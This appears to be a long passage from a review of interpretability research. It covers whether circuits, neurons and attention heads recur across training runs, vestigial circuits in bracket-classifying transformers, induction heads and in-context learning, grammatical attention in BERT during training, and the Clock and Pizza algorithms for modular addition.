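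A circuit can vary between samples without changing the conclusion drawn from it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of autoencoder features. For a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, two samples of examples gave circuits that shared only 58% of their connections, but the resulting vectors had a similarity of 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so individual connections make little difference. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that this direction affects sycophancy than that any particular diagram of the circuit is correct.

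### Neurons and heads in retrained models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For every neuron in one model, Gurnee and colleagues found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other models' neurons. If the average correlation is 0.8 for a neuron's best matches and 0.2 for the best mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but noted that there is no principled threshold.

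By this standard, about 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal (1,253 of 98,304). The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to text after a comma, and another to medical writing. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a follow-up that removed such neurons, found that over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints.

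The low percentages limit claims about individual neurons more than claims about what a layer represents. The test counts a match only when a single neuron in one model behaves like a single neuron in another. If the second model spreads the same information over ten neurons, the test finds no match, so models with low percentages may still have learned many of the same things.

Attention heads recur more often, but unevenly. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 model designs, with 50 training runs for each of the smaller designs and five for each of the largest. The researchers matched every head to the one whose attention was most similar in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell as the prompts grew longer.

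Some of the stability in early layers may come from how heads are matched across runs. Heads in these layers resemble one another, so almost any of them has a close match in another run, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable across runs.

Bali and colleagues also report that in deeper layers, the unstable heads had more influence on the model than other heads in the same layer. A researcher who kept only heads that recur in every run would therefore discard some of the most influential ones.

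### The same job in a different head

Larger patterns often recur in another training run even when their location changes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. Disabling them worsened the match between the model's representations and human judgements of meaning more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did.

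In nine more runs of the same model, the largest rise in this kind of attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the most attention to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. The claim that a head in layer 3 does this is therefore true of only some runs, although such a head formed early in training in all of them.

The function of these heads is less certain than the timing. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two original heads mostly attended to "of", the word just before the noun. That head may simply attend to the previous word, which is useful here because English adjectives usually come directly before nouns. Rivière and Trott also ran the ablations only on the main model, so the nine extra runs reproduced the observations but didn't test the ablation results.

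In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found the same contrast for previous-word heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each. The heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all sizes, but their layers varied. Trott suggests asking separately whether components in two models have the same function, position, timing, relations to other components, and weights. Components must at least have the same function to count as the same mechanism, but this study measured only where the heads attend.

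*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared what model components do across training checkpoints and model sizes, but not across random seeds. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names in the indirect-object task after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head learned to continue sequences such as days of the week, then lost this ability late in training as a third head took over. The model's performance did not fall in either case.

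To see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the known circuit contributed at successive checkpoints. The heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect of all components that could have written it, and the earlier steps generally accounted for more than 50%. These shares stayed steady after the circuit formed and were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

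The models mostly agreed, but the smallest solved the task without the heads that detect repeated words, which the larger ones used. Heads that suppress repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 Small, where they lowered the correct name's score, but helped in Pythia, where they lowered the wrong name's score. The evidence covers only simple tasks and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

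### A false claim or the wrong level

When a finding fails to recur, the original claim may have been false, or it may have been true but too specific. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be alike. For the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, claims at these levels might be:

| Level | Example of a claim | What would contradict it in a new run |
|---|---|---|
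| Function | The model answers "Mary" | It prefers "John" |
| Algorithm | It finds the repeated name and copies the other one | It reaches "Mary" by other steps |
| Representation | Its activations record which name was repeated | This information is missing |
| Implementation | A single head copies the name | Many components share the copying |

The head stopped copying names during training, but other heads continued the same steps. So the claim that this head does the copying throughout training is false, though the claim about the algorithm could still be true. Algorithms can also vary, as they do between small networks trained on modular addition.

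Researchers can excuse a failed replication by retreating to a more general claim, since almost any result is compatible with the network "somehow" representing names. The general claim needs its own test, one that it could have failed, as when Tigges and colleagues measured each step. It is also more convincing if researchers choose the level of generality before they look at the new runs.

Biderman and colleagues point out that studying several seeds already involves such a choice, because it treats the details of each run as noise. This is reasonable for a theory of how language models learn, but not for an engineer repairing one particular model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges the same tension. Its maps of four training runs have the same large-scale structure, but one part of it develops differently in two of the runs, and the paper doesn't identify the cause.

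Recurrence is also weak evidence that a network relies on a pattern. Selective neurons appeared early in all ten image classifiers that Ranadive and colleagues trained, but much of this selectivity was unnecessary in the finished networks. An incidental pattern will recur in every run if the data or the architecture produces it.

### Two rules for bracket strings

An incidental pattern that varies between runs can be informative in a different way, if it varies together with the networks' behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires only

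$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings that satisfied only the counting rule. The table also includes a third rule, which looks only at the first symbol:

| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
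|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | true | true | true |
| `((()` | training | false | false | true |
| `)))(` | training | false | false | false |
| `())(` | new | true | false | true |
| `)(()` | new | true | false | false |

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five sets of initial weights with three data orders. All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, each model's score was the share it called false, so 0% means perfect counting and 100% means perfect nesting.

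The scores covered nearly the whole range, with 66 models at exactly 0% and 28 at 90% or higher. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order could move the score by more than 90 percentage points. Tests on familiar strings would have shown no difference between these models.

One group of 18 models followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered true whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket, which gave a score of about 55%. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it misclassifies half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned it early and later suppressed it, but only for the kind of string they saw in training.

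Two observations support this explanation. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded structure, and all 18 models had one layer and were trained without it. One-layer models that ended up counting also often passed through a stage with the same 55% score. Li and colleagues confirmed the rule on individual strings at the few checkpoints they had saved, but they didn't locate the parts of the network that carry it out, so the vestigial circuit remains a hypothesis. If they are right, removing the circuit would not have visibly changed the models' answers on familiar data, even though it decided their answers on new data.

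### Heads that predict a rule and suppress it

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. A position violates the nesting condition if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position does. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string separated violating positions from the others on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. The violating positions could all get more weight than the others, or all get less. For example, a head separates the positions in `())(` if it gives the third a weight of 0.6 and the others no more than 0.2.

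Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most new strings, but only 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head. No first-layer head was hierarchical, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

They also made predictions for models they had held out. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, where guessing gives 0.5:

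| Information used | Other models with familiar settings | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay predicted the rule better than attention patterns did when the combination of the two settings was familiar, so looking inside the models was unnecessary. For new combinations, the settings were almost useless as predictors, but the attention patterns still helped.

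Li and colleagues tested whether the heads implement the nesting rule by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the pattern. In models with violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, the nesting score fell, as expected if the heads support the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. In models with these heads, the score rose, so the heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave the same result.

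However, the heads that suppressed the rule were not exactly the ones used to predict it. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. Ablation raised the score in models whose heads were sign-matching on new strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. Heads that were sign-matching on new strings also predicted the rule, as 94% of the models that had them followed it, so prediction and suppression did occur together.

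A common cause could explain this. A head can single out violations only if an earlier part of the network has tracked the nesting. A model with that information can follow the nesting rule, and may also develop heads that respond to the information without helping the model follow the rule. Weight decay made sign-matching heads more common, so Li and colleagues doubt that these heads are vestigial. They suggest that the heads are side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new inputs.

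The ablations also show why testing only on familiar data can mislead. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar data by just 0.6% on average, and this change correlated only weakly with the change on new strings (0.24). A model may have backups that work on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere, so a component that looks dispensable in an ordinary ablation may matter a great deal on unusual inputs.

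### Questions about unicorns

The second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, the first auxiliary verb was also the auxiliary of the main clause, so a model could follow a rule of moving either one to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that moves the first auxiliary starts the question with "doesn't", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary starts it with "does".

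In 59 of the models, an early head put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% (about 45) applied the main-clause rule to new sentences. Those 45 made up 85% of all the models that applied the rule, which implies that about 8 of the 20 models without the head applied it too. The head is useful for predicting whether a model follows the rule, but less so than in the bracket task.

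Ablating these heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left performance on familiar sentences perfect, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule measurably. The suppression in the bracket models is therefore one possible outcome rather than a general result, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Incidental patterns as warning signs

Li and colleagues propose judging interpretations partly by how well they predict behaviour on unseen inputs, whether or not the patterns they describe cause that behaviour. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Dyeing the hair would not change the response, but its natural colour still helps predict it. Similarly, a developer with several equally accurate models could use attention patterns to choose which one to test first on unusual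 inputs.

The pattern would be a poor target for editing, though. Strengthening a sign-matching head to make a model follow the nesting rule might have the opposite effect. Training models to display the pattern could also break its connection with the rule, because a model might learn the pattern without the computation that normally accompanies it.

Even without such pressure, someone has to establish what the sign means. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of models, knew the two main candidate rules, and could generate inputs on which the rules disagree. A developer of a large language model usually has one final model and no complete list of the rules it might follow. Individual heads may also matter less in larger models. Even among the bracket models, the prediction was less accurate for those with unfamiliar settings, though they differed from the others only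 in depth and weight decay.

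## Did the pattern matter while the network was learning?

Even if a pattern recurs in every training run and ablation shows that the finished networks rely on it for some ability, a network may not need the pattern to learn that ability. A pattern can also matter more during learning than afterwards. Class-selective neurons, for example, seem to have helped mainly early in training. To study learning itself, researchers either apply the same analysis to many checkpoints or change the training to promote or suppress the pattern.

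### Necessary now, or necessary to learn

Suppose that both units of the two-unit network copy the input $x$, and that training adjusts two weights until the output equals $x$:

$$y = w_a a + w_b b$$

If training ends with $w_a = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, removing $a$ destroys the output, so the finished network depends on $a$. But if a researcher had held $w_a$ at zero throughout training, $w_b$ would have risen to 1 and the network would have learned the task just as well. Leavitt and Morcos raised this objection to ablating selective neurons, and Barez and colleagues made the same point about attention heads.

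Checkpoints saved during training show whether a pattern appeared before or after an ability. If the pattern appeared only afterward, the network didn't need it to acquire the ability. If the pattern appeared first, the network may have needed it, or another change may have produced both.

Disabling a component at every checkpoint gives more information than timing alone. In a study of how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb", the researchers disabled selected attention heads at each checkpoint and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads. Trott reports in *How a model got its weights* that disabling the selected heads made no difference early on, when the model couldn't yet distinguish the meanings, but hurt performance after that. The damage was smaller in larger models because several heads were redundant. The experiment ties the heads to the ability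 over most of training, but a model that had never formed them might have learned to tell the meanings apart in another way.

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra proposes that anyone interpreting a trained model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She thinks this can support an interpretation as well as undermine it. For example, it is hard to tell from a finished model whether it groups words by grammar or only by how often they occur together. But during training, language models learn local relations first, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This makes the grammatical interpretation more credible.

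### Classifiers that only looked slow

Saphra's main example comes from her own research. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT, each trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. Their scores were similar on ordinary test sentences but varied on trick questions. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a classifier that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

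To see how the copies were related, the researchers mixed the weights of two copies in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

If two copies each have a loss of 0.3 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.5, a barrier of at least 0.2 separates them. Copies with no such barrier between them lie in the same basin. The copies formed two clusters, one that tended to ignore word order and grammar and another that used rules based on sentence structure.

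Saphra saw that the worse cluster might only be an earlier stage of training, which every run would leave if it trained for long enough. The clusters would then mean that some runs are slower than others, not that training can end in either of two basins, each with its own strategy.

On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues used checkpoints to follow runs during training. Runs near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes moved to the better one, while runs near its centre moved deeper into it. The runs near the centre were therefore not just late in leaving, though some might still leave with much longer training. An early checkpoint may help predict which strategy the finished classifier will use.

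### Attention heads that follow grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and others used both methods on the attention heads that had prompted Saphra's doubts. These heads, in BERT, link words by grammatical relation, a pattern the paper calls syntactic attention structure. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another may connect it with "builds".

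The researchers measured the structure by choosing the best head for each type of relation and checking how often its strongest attention fell on the grammatically correct word. They measured grammatical ability with 67 sets of sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

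Across the 25 copies of BERT in the MultiBERTs collection, the structure did not correlate with grammatical ability or with the loss, which gave reason to doubt that it mattered.

Training told a different story. Chen and colleagues trained three copies of BERT and located abrupt changes by looking for the time $t$ at which a measure $f$ accelerates most:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

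If a score is 20, 22 and 50 at three successive checkpoints, it rises by 2 and then by 28, so the acceleration at the middle checkpoint is $28 - 2 = 26$. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attention structure appeared almost all at once at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Grammatical ability jumped shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so they didn't come from a scoring threshold.

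Since the order of events can't prove a cause, the researchers also changed the training. They added a term to BERT's usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. The maximum is over all heads in all layers, because one specialised head is enough for the structure to exist. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. If the strongest attention between "ugly" and "nests" is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, $\gamma$ is 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a text with 500 such pairs adds 0.45 to the loss.

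The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Grammatical attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar (%), step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar (%), step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

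When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the models' grammatical ability never jumped. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the models still scored well above 50%, so they had learned some grammar without it. The researchers acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

Promoting the structure gave no clear gain in grammar and made the model much worse at predicting words. Its average on a set of language-understanding tasks was 59% at step 100,000, compared with 74% for ordinary training. In these models, grammatical ability also rose before the structure had finished forming, which suggests that a partly formed structure is enough. If all 25 copies had enough of the structure, that could explain the lack of correlation across them.

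The structure also competed with another way of making predictions, which seems to have relied more on distant context. When the researchers suppressed the structure, the loss began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual, and for a while these models did better than ordinary ones. Their predictions improved first for long stretches of text and only later for short ones, and their attention depended less on how close a word was.

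The researchers therefore tried letting the model learn the other strategy first. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly but significantly lower than with ordinary training. The gain in grammar was not significant. The researchers had also picked 3,000 steps because that setting gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, which tends to make the benefit look larger than it is. The advantage was gone by step 300,000.

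Suppressing the structure for longer did lasting harm. Past a certain point, the structure no longer appeared abruptly, even after the penalty ended. The worst models were those for which the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was taking hold.

The penalty may have reduced grammatical ability partly by limiting access to nearby words. Words that depend on each other are often neighbours, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Penalising attention to equally close but unrelated words would help to separate this effect from the loss of the structure itself. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be something closely associated with the structure, but they point out that grammatical ability always followed the structure, even when they shifted its timing.

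These experiments give much better evidence that the structure matters for learning than pruning heads from a finished model does. They don't show whether a finished BERT still uses those heads for grammar, so the heads could be vestigial in Saphra's sense.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the first two appearances of "Mrs" are followed by "Dursley". A model with induction heads therefore wrongly gives "Dursley" a high probability after the third "Mrs", where the next word is "Potter".

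The process takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came before. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$). Induction heads formed in the same window.

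The researchers then made induction heads easier to form. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. They let each head blend the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested this by changing the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. This normally takes two layers, because the head has to match on the token before the one it attends to. The modified models mix each token's attention key with the previous token's key, in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1 that is learned during training, so a single layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise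 never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training also eliminated almost all in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues stressed that the evidence was weaker for large models. They had no ablations of their largest models and only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also suggested a possible common cause. Models may learn to combine layers in general in this window, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The score could also stay constant after the window while the mechanism behind it changed.

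In-context learning can also mean the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two meanings. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. They identified function-vector heads by taking each head's average activation on prompts with correct examples, inserting it into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

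The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads would therefore also remove function-vector heads, which encoded the task.

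Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. By the loss-based measure, however, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

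The results of other researchers' ablations also depend on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters guessing on synthetic sequences, while removing random heads had little effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate set of heads copies whole words, and that models without token-level induction heads paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the ordinary neurons in the same layer did at least comparable damage.

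### Training with fewer induction heads, or more

Induction heads could still be necessary for learning few-shot tasks even if large models don't need them afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia models and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no induction heads started with high function-vector scores. They conjectured that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

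Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the tokens. For example, if "the Dursleys" had already appeared in a passage, "Dursleys" after the next "the" did not count toward the loss.

The model was then tested on 34 tasks that copying can't solve, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". In some tasks the right answer may happen to appear in an earlier example, so another version of the test prevented this.

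| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with no example sharing the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with suppressed copying learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary one. It formed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for the tasks. So this kind of learning does not require the abrupt appearance of many strong induction heads. It might require a weaker form of induction, because one strong head and several weak ones remained.

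Şahin and colleagues also explain the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues had seen. When they measured it only on tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden change, so the jump had mostly reflected the model learning to copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, likewise connect induction heads to repetition in the data. Whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably one token follows the other. When they form depends on batch size and context length, but not on model size.

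Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the opposite experiment, trying to promote induction by mixing short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At a billion parameters, the intervention didn't promote the heads as intended, since they peaked in an earlier layer and more strongly in the model trained without it.

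They also removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, and the same number of random heads, and measured the percentage change in the score on 19 few-shot tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary, induction heads removed | Ordinary, random heads removed | Extra copying, induction heads removed | Extra copying, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
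| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The ordinary models depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra copying produced redundant heads, making induction more visible but not more important. The numbers are noisy, since removing random heads produced a gain of 17%. They also don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because this ablation did not exclude function-vector heads.

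Together, the experiments show that induction heads are a crucial mechanism for exact copying. Their importance for learning a task from examples shrinks as models grow, and most of them seem unnecessary for acquiring that ability during training.

### The case for a science of training

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to treat a model as a snapshot of a training process and to ask why it developed a behaviour at all. Interpretability researchers usually try to explain why a model produced a particular output, whereas an explanation of why the behaviour developed could apply to every model that the same training produces. Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult tasks: predicting a property of a model before training ends, correcting a training run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired property. Developers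 can already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget, and the group hopes to extend this to abilities, biases and safety.

They present induction heads as a success story because researchers have followed the heads' link with in-context learning through training and across settings. The link is less settled than this implies. They cite Yin and Steinhardt for the claim that memorisation makes models rely less on these heads, but Yin and Steinhardt's experiments compared two mechanisms for learning from the prompt and didn't measure memorisation.

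The paper answers four objections. Some engineers think that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough, since AI keeps improving. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this success but argue that without a theory nobody can foresee failures or know whether a fix will work at a larger scale. They also answer those who consider neural networks too complex or too random for theory, arguing that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and that even rough regularities already support useful predictions.

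A third objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, whether or not people understand the results. The paper argues that this would speed up the production of models whose failures remain poorly understood. That is a good answer if the automated research aims only at better models, but automated researchers could also study training. Finally, people who work on safety may feel they can't wait for a theory. The paper accepts that short-term fixes are often necessary, but it attributes recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to the habit of correcting models only after training.

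None of these replies shows that every claim about a mechanism needs a study of training, and Saphra accepts in the essay that some don't.

### Checkpoints, costs and side effects

Most researchers can't study the training of the largest models, because they have only the finished weights or no weights at all. Public collections with checkpoints, such as Pythia and MultiBERTs, contain models that are small by current standards, and even these may have too few checkpoints. Only five of the 25 MultiBERTs runs include checkpoints from the middle of training. Chen and colleagues found these too far apart to show the abrupt appearance of grammatical attention, so they had to train BERT again.

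Retraining takes a lot of computing power, so the number of runs is usually small. The main results of Şahin and colleagues come from one seed per condition, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. In one of their most useful controls, they excluded the same number of tokens from the loss but chose them at random. The model trained this way repeated random tokens almost as well as the ordinary one (93.5%), so the decline in copying didn't come from having fewer tokens to learn from. They stopped that run at step 5,000 of 19,900 because they lacked computing power.

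Changing the training also affects more than the pattern being studied. At step 5,000, the model with suppressed copying had a loss of 3.76 on ordinary text, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the random control. The extra copying in Sabry and Belz's experiment raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Some of that increase may have occurred because the copied sequences replaced natural text. When an ability disappears after such an intervention, the general damage may be responsible. The result is easier to interpret when the ability survives, as few-shot learning did when copying was suppressed.

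## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests, and what should a study then report?

Two incompatible explanations can both pass all the tests described so far. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input, and they know the mathematics of the task completely, but they have still disagreed about which algorithm the network uses.

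### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so $10 + 3 = 1$ modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer did such sums. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that algorithm "Clock" and showed that similar networks can use a different one.

In the Clock algorithm, the network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle:

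$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The sums are modulo $p$, and the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

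Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight. Both learned to add modulo 59, and both arranged the numbers in circles. But the Clock algorithm uses attention to multiply, and the second network could not do that. It used an algorithm the researchers called "Pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The scores are

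$$\left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This requires absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the points $(0.5, -0.87)$ and $(0, 1)$. The midpoint, $(0.25, 0.07)$, lies at an angle of 15°, and doubling this also gives 30°. However, the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the Pizza score is low. The score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

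| Sum modulo 12 | Difference | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza column. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

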